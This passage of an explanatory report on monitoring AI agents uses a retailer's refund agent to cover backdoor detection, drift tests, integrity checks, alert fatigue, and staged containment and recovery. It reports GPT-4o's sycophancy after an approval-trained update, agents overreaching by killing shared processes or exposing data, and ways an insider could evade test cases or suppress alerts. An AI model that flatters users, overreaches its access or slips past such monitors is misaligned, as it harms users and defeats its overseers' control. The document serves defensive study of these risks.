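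Experiments on four language models matched this prediction. With 10,000 triggering examples and a learnable rule, the backdoor worked with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender reconstructed the rule with 85% to 93% accuracy. With a rule designed to be hard to learn, both the backdoor and the defender stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing.

This is encouraging for a retailer worried about corrupted training data, but the retailer needs examples that trigger the backdoor, which usually come from testing or from an investigation after something has gone wrong. Kaneko also distinguishes reconstructing a hidden rule from noticing that a model has one, and the result covers only reconstruction.

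### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A change can also escape detection because nobody measures the behaviour it affects. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the chatbot became sycophantic (it tried too hard to please). No attacker was involved, but a change in the feedback channel had altered the model's behaviour and passed OpenAI's tests.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes intended to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reinforcement learning reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably amplified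 the shift because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Before release, OpenAI ran its usual evaluations, and the model's behaviour generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares the results with the old one. Those users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. OpenAI released the model because the evaluations and A/B test looked good, despite the testers' concerns.

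OpenAI began rolling out the new version of GPT‑4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that it praised almost any idea, including delusional and destructive ones. By Sunday, OpenAI had recognised a problem, and late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

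This change was large enough that people noticed it within days, without statistics. The tests missed it because they measured features on which the new version looked at least as good as the old one. The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model had been trained on the same kind of rating in the update. A model trained to win approval will tend to score well on approval, so this measure was poorly suited to revealing the problem. A retailer that trained its refund agent on customer ratings and then monitored customer ratings would make the same mistake.

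OpenAI has since said that it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good. The account of what went wrong comes from OpenAI itself.

### Fixed baselines and known tasks

The simplest defence against slow change is to keep a fixed baseline as well as the moving one. In the example of corrupted feedback, the refund agent's approvals reach 6% after ten weeks, which is only 0.2 points above the 30-day average but a full point above the fixed baseline. The fixed baseline will also flag every legitimate change since it was made, so a person has to approve each replacement, and the retailer should keep the earlier versions.

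*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language-model systems safely, recommends testing each update on a permanent set of requests and a fresh one. It measures drift as the share of requests on which two consecutive versions choose a different outcome, such as answering or escalating. This measure can't detect a change within an outcome, such as a retailer's agent refunding $48 instead of $38. Comparing only consecutive versions can also miss gradual drift. Twelve updates that each change 0.5% of outcomes in the same direction can add up to 6%, so the retailer should also compare the latest version with the first approved one.

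Known test tasks help even more, because the retailer can choose cases that an alteration is likely to affect. Suppose nine requests in 1,000 involve a fault that is likely but not obvious. The unaltered agent pays 5% of these by mistake and the altered agent pays 60%, which accounts for the whole rise from 5.0% to 5.5%. If the retailer tests the agent only on such cases, the divergence per case is 1.14, and detection takes about 13.8/1.14, or roughly 12 test cases, instead of 54,000 ordinary decisions.

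*PRISM* (2026), a tool for customer-service prompts, runs its full set of tests on the deployed prompt every day to catch a change within 24 hours. Such tests can find only the failures that someone thought to test for, and they will almost certainly not include a rare trigger. They also have to resemble the agent's job. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) checks models with ten simple questions, such as the sum of 2 and 2, which the refund agent would answer correctly under either version of its guidance. An insider who knows the test cases could manipulate the agent without changing their results, so the retailer should restrict access to the cases and replace some regularly.

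A different kind of test checks for any change to the model, whatever its effect. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes one that repeatedly requests a single token from a rented model and compares the probabilities the model assigns. It detected changes as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of existing methods. The test works only if the supplier reveals those probabilities, and it can't distinguish an authorised update from an unauthorised one. But the retailer could use it to decide when to repeat its other tests.

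### Comparison with an unaltered copy

A retailer can also send the same requests to the live agent and to a protected copy with the approved prompt. The copy uses stored tool results, so it makes no real payments. Both agents handle the same mix of products and customers, so a sale on small appliances can't cause a false alarm.

Random variation still limits the comparison between the live agent and its unedited copy. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that, in the study by Chen and colleagues, the same model version disagreed with itself 2.8% or 7.0% of the time. Suppose two identical refund agents disagree on 20 of 1,000 daily requests, with each paying ten that the other refuses. After one is edited, the live agent pays 15 that the copy refuses, and the copy pays ten that the live agent refuses. The difference of five is no larger than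 ordinary daily variation, so the retailer might need two weeks or more of data to be confident that the live agent has changed. If the identical agents disagreed on only two requests a day, the same edit would make the comparison six against one, and a few days would be enough.

Researchers have developed similar comparisons to check whether suppliers serve the models they advertise. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compared 31 services offering Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta released, and found that 11 services differed. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares each response from a service with several from a trusted copy of the model. *You've Changed* (2025) compares text samples collected at different times, so it needs no copy of the weights. It detected some changes caused by subtle prompt injection.

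These methods work best when the whole model has changed. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tested detection when a supplier substitutes another model for only some responses. With 20% of responses substituted, the test detected the substitution only about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate. *You've Changed* reports better results with mixtures of models, so the limit depends on the method and the models. But the edited guidance changes the outcome of at most about 1% of refund requests, which is much harder to detect than a change to 20% of responses.

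A retailer that rents a closed model can't copy its weights, but it can run a second copy of the agent with the approved prompt on the same rented model. Comparing this copy with the live agent would reveal an edited prompt. If the supplier changed the model, both would change, so the comparison would not reveal it.

### Checks on outcomes and integrity

Outcome checks test whether the refunds were correct, regardless of how often the agent pays. Suppose an auditor inspects the returned items and finds that two of the usual 50 automatic refunds a day did not meet the approved rule. After the edit, seven of 55 do not. The share of wrong refunds rises from 4% to about 13%, and the divergence is 0.064 per audited refund. The delay is 13.8/0.064, or about 215 audits. The retailer could finish those in four days if it audited every automatic refund, or in about three weeks at ten a day. The auditor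 has to work from the approved guidance and the returned items, since the agent's notes may repeat the altered rule.

Integrity checks avoid the statistical problem because they examine the agent's components instead of its behaviour. Comparing prompt hashes, for example, can detect a changed prompt even if the change would affect only one request in 20,000. Narajala and Narayan recommend checking hashes or signatures of an agent's code and model before it runs and periodically afterwards. They recommend the same checks for stored memory and important settings, and suggest using hardware attestation to verify the state of the machine running the agent.

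These checks show only that a component matches the version somebody approved. A customer usually can't hash a model it rents, and a backdoor a malicious trainer planted before delivery would be part of the approved version. The GPT-4o update would have passed every integrity check, because OpenAI had authorised each change. Corrupted ratings in an otherwise legitimate training process also produce a properly signed model, so the retailer has to find the problem through test tasks and audits.

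## Alerts, human review and response

A mismatched hash leaves little doubt that something has changed. Most monitors produce weaker evidence, and a person has to decide what each alert means. How well people do this depends partly on how many alerts are false.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 sessions a day, and ten of these, or one in 10,000, are manipulated. The monitor has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, so each day it produces:

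- true alerts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- false alerts: 99,990 × 0.01 = about 1,000

Only 9.5 of roughly 1,009 alerts are real, or 0.94%. Many people would expect a much higher share from a monitor that is right about 99% of normal sessions. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy, because it ignores how rare the event was to begin with. In general, the share of alerts that are real is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

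where π is the share of sessions that are manipulated, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Half of the alerts are real when the two terms in the denominator are equal, so

f = πd / (1 − π) = 0.0001 × 0.95 / 0.9999 = 0.000095

The monitor could then flag only about one normal session in 10,500, a false-alarm rate roughly 100 times lower than before. Improving the detection rate instead would hardly help, because at the earlier false-alarm rate only 1% of alerts would be real even if the monitor caught all ten manipulated sessions.

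Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) made this argument about computer break-ins. It considered a small network with a million log entries a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten entries. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it could flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless entries if two-thirds of its alarms were to be real. In the published tests Axelsson reviewed, the anomaly detectors had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high, while a few other systems came close to the required rate. Those detectors are long out of date, but the arithmetic applies to any monitor looking for something rare.

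False alerts also take time. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) uses a rate of 12 alerts an hour for each analyst. At that pace, 1,009 alerts take 84 hours. The company therefore needs ten or eleven analysts working eight-hour shifts, each of whom would see about one real case a day.

### What Snowflake's reviewers found

In 2026, the data company Snowflake published the results of such a review, which covered 610 internal sessions that its detector had flagged as dangerous.

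| Result of the review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

Even if all 28 unresolved cases turned out to be real, 92% of the flags would still be false alarms. Much of the authorised work involved the same steps as an attack, such as checking permissions or reviewing a system's defences. Snowflake found that neither those steps nor the model's confidence could replace knowing who had authorised what.

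The detector mainly looks for cyber misuse by people who use agents, not for manipulation in general, so it would probably miss a refund agent that had started approving slightly more than it should. Snowflake also cautions that these figures don't measure accuracy in production. The review covered only flagged sessions, so it can't show how many dangerous ones the detector missed.

Adding context can remove many false alerts. In a separate trial, Snowflake ran a two-stage version on about 6,000 sessions from staff who test its security by attacking it. The detector initially found risky activity by all of them, but raised no alerts once it factored in their authorised scope. Among about 12,000 sessions from ordinary engineers, it flagged three people. One case was a real incident in which an agent had terminated a process for every user of a shared workspace.

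This approach makes the record of authorisations a target, because anyone who can add a false entry can suppress an alert. The record needs the same protection as the approved prompt.

### How people respond to too many alerts

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from handling too many alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) proposes measuring it by the share of alerts that nobody investigates, the share of harmless events that analysts label malicious, and the fall in analysts' accuracy during a shift. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two possible causes. People may have too much to process, or they may stop reacting to an alert they have seen many times. Hiring more reviewers helps more with workload than with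 repetition.

Hospitals have studied alert overrides for decades. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a review, reports that clinicians at two university hospitals overrode 1,183 of 1,302 drug-allergy alerts, or 91%. At two other medical centres, the share rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. Many of these overrides may have been correct, since the alerts were often not specific enough to be useful. Nobody can tell good judgement from inattention using an override rate unless they know which alerts should have been overridden.

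Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that tested whether users would refuse a dangerous command. The company's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. While 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

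Anthropic published the study to support replacing these requests with its own automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than on their own projects. But more than 80% of them approved the dangerous command even early in a session, which suggests that fatigue is only part of the problem.

Participants did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), but those asked to approve actions as they arose still allowed 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw (40.3%).

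The content of a request matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, including some of those 80, the request didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script may give the script's name but not its contents.

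Habitual approval can also corrupt feedback without an attacker. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping reviews under time pressure. If an agent learned its permissions from those clicks, it would treat approvals given out of habit or haste as real consent.

### When more review makes oversight worse

Sending more actions to human reviewers in response to these risks can backfire. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates how. In one version, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 cases, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further case, until reliability reaches a minimum of 20%. When software escalated all 125 proposed actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it escalated only the riskiest 64% of actions.

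These numbers depend on an invented fatigue curve and on actions chosen to be difficult, and Turan presents them as a reason to study real reviewers. The general point is still plausible, because every routine case uses attention that reviewers may need for a dangerous one.

An attacker can exploit this limit by creating events that demand attention. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google DeepMind's researchers expect attacks designed to cause approval fatigue. *RADAMS* (2021), a study of deliberate alert overload, models an attention threshold beyond which new alerts make inspection less efficient. The threshold depends on the reviewer's expertise and the type of alert. It can be zero if every alert is very complex, in which case any interruption makes inspection less efficient.

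A sudden surge is therefore a reason to slow the agent down, not to ask reviewers to work faster.

### Making the queue manageable

Layers of automatic review, like OpenAI's, remove many false alarms before they reach people, but they also discard some real cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that a second, more careful stage in its classifier cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. The second stage also raised the share of real overreaching actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, though that test included only 52 such actions.

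Grouping alerts reduces the number of decisions reviewers must make without discarding any alerts. A single edit to the refund agent's prompt may trigger 40 alerts. The retailer can group them by agent, prompt hash and time, so that a reviewer opens one case and reads a few examples. The case should list every type of alert it contains, or a forged approval could go unnoticed among 39 routine warnings.

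The retailer can then rank the cases by risk. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested a score that combines five signs:

- the detection rule has a high severity rating;
- many alerts concern the same machine or user within a short time;
- those alerts are of several different types;
- the type of alert is rare;
- the alerts don't recur at regular intervals, as those from automated maintenance often do.

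The combined score, which needs no training data, had an average AUROC of 0.92 across eight datasets, compared with 0.72 for severity alone. In a queue with 1,000 false alerts, a real alert would have on average about 80 false ones ahead of it, instead of 280. However, Uetz and colleagues used conventional security alerts, mostly from test networks, and an agent's alerts may follow different patterns.

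A limit on alerts per agent stops one agent from filling the whole queue. Once an agent reaches its limit, the software should restrict it and open a single urgent case. If the software dropped further alerts instead, an attacker could use up the limit and then act unseen. According to Anthropic, Claude Code has a limit of this kind and stops to ask the user after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session.

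Seeded test alerts show whether reviewers are still paying attention. The retailer mixes altered sessions into the queue and records how many the clerks catch, much as Anthropic did with its dangerous command. The test cases must not be able to move real money. Adding 50 test alerts a day to the earlier queue of 1,009 would take about four more hours of review. It would also raise the share of alerts that deserve action from 0.9% to 5.6%, which would give reviewers more reason to look closely.

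*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends tracking how often people accept an agent's output, rotating them between tasks, and not letting people give approvals they benefit from. Asking fewer but larger questions may also help. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests for single actions but 39% of proposed plans. Plans may contain more to object to, so this difference doesn't prove that people read them more carefully.

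Letting users write permission rules in advance is less promising. In the first 94 usable submissions analyzed in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, the share of overreach blocked was 25 percentage points lower among people who wrote rules than among people who approved actions as they arose. Only 16 participants wrote rules, so the true difference could plausibly be between 10 and 40 points.

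### Containing an agent in stages

Once an alert looks credible, the operator has to limit the damage, often before anyone knows what happened. Shutting an agent down can cause damage of its own. Wang and colleagues give the example of a trading agent that stops halfway through a series of trades and leaves its owner exposed to losses. Their framework, MI9, therefore has four levels of containment:

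1. **Monitoring.** The agent keeps working, but the software records more and a person must approve high-risk decisions.
2. **Planning intervention.** The agent finishes its current task but can't start new plans or change its goals until someone has reviewed it.
3. **Tool restriction.** The agent loses access to certain tools or can only read data.
4. **Execution isolation.** The agent runs in a controlled environment where its tools return realistic responses but have no outside effect.

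For the refund agent, the first level could mean sending every payment to a clerk for review. The second would do little beyond ending the day's work, because each refund is a separate short session. The third could mean removing the payment tool but keeping the order lookup. At the fourth, investigators could watch how the agent handles doubtful claims without any money being paid out.

The level depends on the agent's risk tier and on factors such as the money at stake and whether the action can be undone. If the agent has launched other agents, the operator may have to restrict those too, since they may hold permissions it passed on. Wang and colleagues reserve termination for critical violations that the four levels fail to contain. The design is reasonable, but their synthetic tests don't show how well each level contains a real agent or how much disruption the restrictions cause.

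### Stopping too early or too late

According to *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, acting on every signal is costly for operators because so many are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

Let p be the probability that an alert is real, W the cost of restricting a normal agent, and L the loss if a manipulated agent keeps running while someone investigates. Restricting the agent is worthwhile when pL is greater than (1 − p)W, which means

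p > W / (W + L)

Suppose an investigation takes an hour, in which the refund agent would normally handle about 42 requests. Stopping the agent for that hour costs $200 in delays and complaints. Sending every payment to a clerk instead costs about $4, because the agent normally makes only about two payments an hour without review, and each extra review takes five minutes at $24 an hour.

The possible loss depends on the manipulation. An attacker with complete control could make 42 payments of up to $50 each, for a total of up to $2,100. The edit from "obvious" to "likely" causes about ten extra refunds a day. If they average $40, the loss is about $17 an hour. The table shows how likely manipulation has to be before each response is worthwhile.

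| Response | Complete control | Edited guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Send every payment to a clerk | 0.2% | 19% |
| Stop the agent | 9% | 92% |

If only 0.94% of alerts are real, a single alert justifies sending payments to a clerk when the retailer fears complete control, but never justifies stopping the agent. If the prompt's hash also doesn't match the approved version, manipulation is far more likely, and stopping the agent may be worthwhile even for the subtle edit.

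The calculation assumes that the response prevents the whole loss, but a clerk who approves payments out of habit would prevent much less. It also assumes a modest financial loss. In March 2026, however, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it, according to Srikumar and Nguyen. When a mistake can't be undone, L is so large that even weak evidence can justify stopping the agent.

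### Recovering from a confirmed manipulation

After confirming that someone edited the refund agent's guidance, the retailer should save copies of the prompt, memory, rules and logs, because repairs may destroy evidence. It should then revoke the credentials that allowed the edit before restoring the prompt, or the attacker could change it again. The agent's own passwords and access tokens need replacing if the attacker could have read them, and so do those of any agents it launched. Some tokens keep working after a password change, so staff have to cancel them separately.

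The next step is to restore a known-good configuration. According to IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*, JetStream Security, which sells software for managing agents, can isolate and regenerate one agent without shutting down the whole system. This is less disruptive, but an agent regenerated from the edited prompt would make the same mistakes. The retailer needs a configuration saved before the first unfamiliar hash appeared, and it has to check the policy rules and the list of clerks as well as the prompt.

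The retailer should check the agent's memory carefully, because if the agent wrote a note that occasional faults qualify for a refund, the note could keep influencing it after the prompt is corrected. The retailer should also exclude feedback collected during the affected period from future training. Before the agent handles real money again, it should pass the known test cases that revealed the difference between "obvious" and "likely".

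Finding the affected decisions may take longer than fixing the agent. In a survey of IT leaders by the software vendor WanAware, about 90% were confident of finding a rogue agent, but only 26% expected to know within minutes how much it had affected, IT Brew reports. If the edit was active for 12 days, the refund agent made about 720 payments without review, of which about 120 were extra. The totals don't show which 120, so staff have to compare all 720 with the approved guidance, which takes 60 hours at 12 payments an hour.

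The retailer can easily reverse some actions, such as a pending payment, which it can cancel. Recovering money from a customer who made an honest claim may lose the retailer goodwill worth more than the refund, and leaked data can't be taken back. Staff should approve each reversal, because an automatic correction based on a faulty list could do more damage.

The retailer also has to tell the people affected. The clerks need to know if they approved payments based on false summaries, and other companies need to know if the agent misused access to their systems. If personal data leaked, the law may require the retailer to notify the authorities and the customers. Customers who received too much money may not need to hear anything. But if someone had tightened the guidance instead, people with valid claims would have gone without refunds, and most would never find out unless the retailer contacted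 them.
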